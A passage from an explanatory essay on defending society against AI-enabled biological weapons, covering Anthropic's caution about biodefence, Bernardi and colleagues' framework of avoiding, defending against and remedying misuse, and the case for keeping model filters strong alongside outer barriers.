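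Anthropic is less hopeful about defence against biological weapons. It considers robust protection hard to build, and finds it difficult to imagine AI helping defenders more than attackers, the way it might with cyberattacks. Protective equipment is a partial answer, since a good mask works against an airborne disease regardless of who designed the disease. But governments have to buy the equipment, store it and persuade people to wear it, and detecting an outbreak saves few lives if officials hesitate to act on the warning.

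Jamie Bernardi and colleagues make the general case for such measures in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). As it becomes cheaper to train a model of a given ability, more developers can do it, so controlling every model becomes harder. Society therefore also has to adapt to abilities that it can't keep from people who would misuse them. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. With online fraud, for example, the police might arrest the fraudster, a bank might block the payment, and an insurer might compensate the victim. The paper describes adaptation as a repeated cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response and putting it into practice.

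Remedies are the weakest of the three for mass death, because nobody can compensate the dead. A repeated cycle may also take longer than open-weight models need to catch up, so the work has to begin before the danger is certain. Anthropic plans to contribute by identifying the most worrying ways someone could use AI to create new weapons, and by sharing proposals for early detection and response with policymakers.

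These outer barriers don't justify weaker filters. The nuclear rule against letting one level of defence make up for another is especially important here, because the developer doesn't control the outer barriers and may not know when they fail.

Nobody knows the probabilities, so it helps that many outer barriers also protect against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. Money spent on them is not wasted if the threat from AI turns out to be a hundred times smaller than Righetti's estimate. This may be why many experts, according to the Federation of American Scientists, were confident that society could meaningfully reduce the risk now, even though they were unsure how or when the danger would arise.
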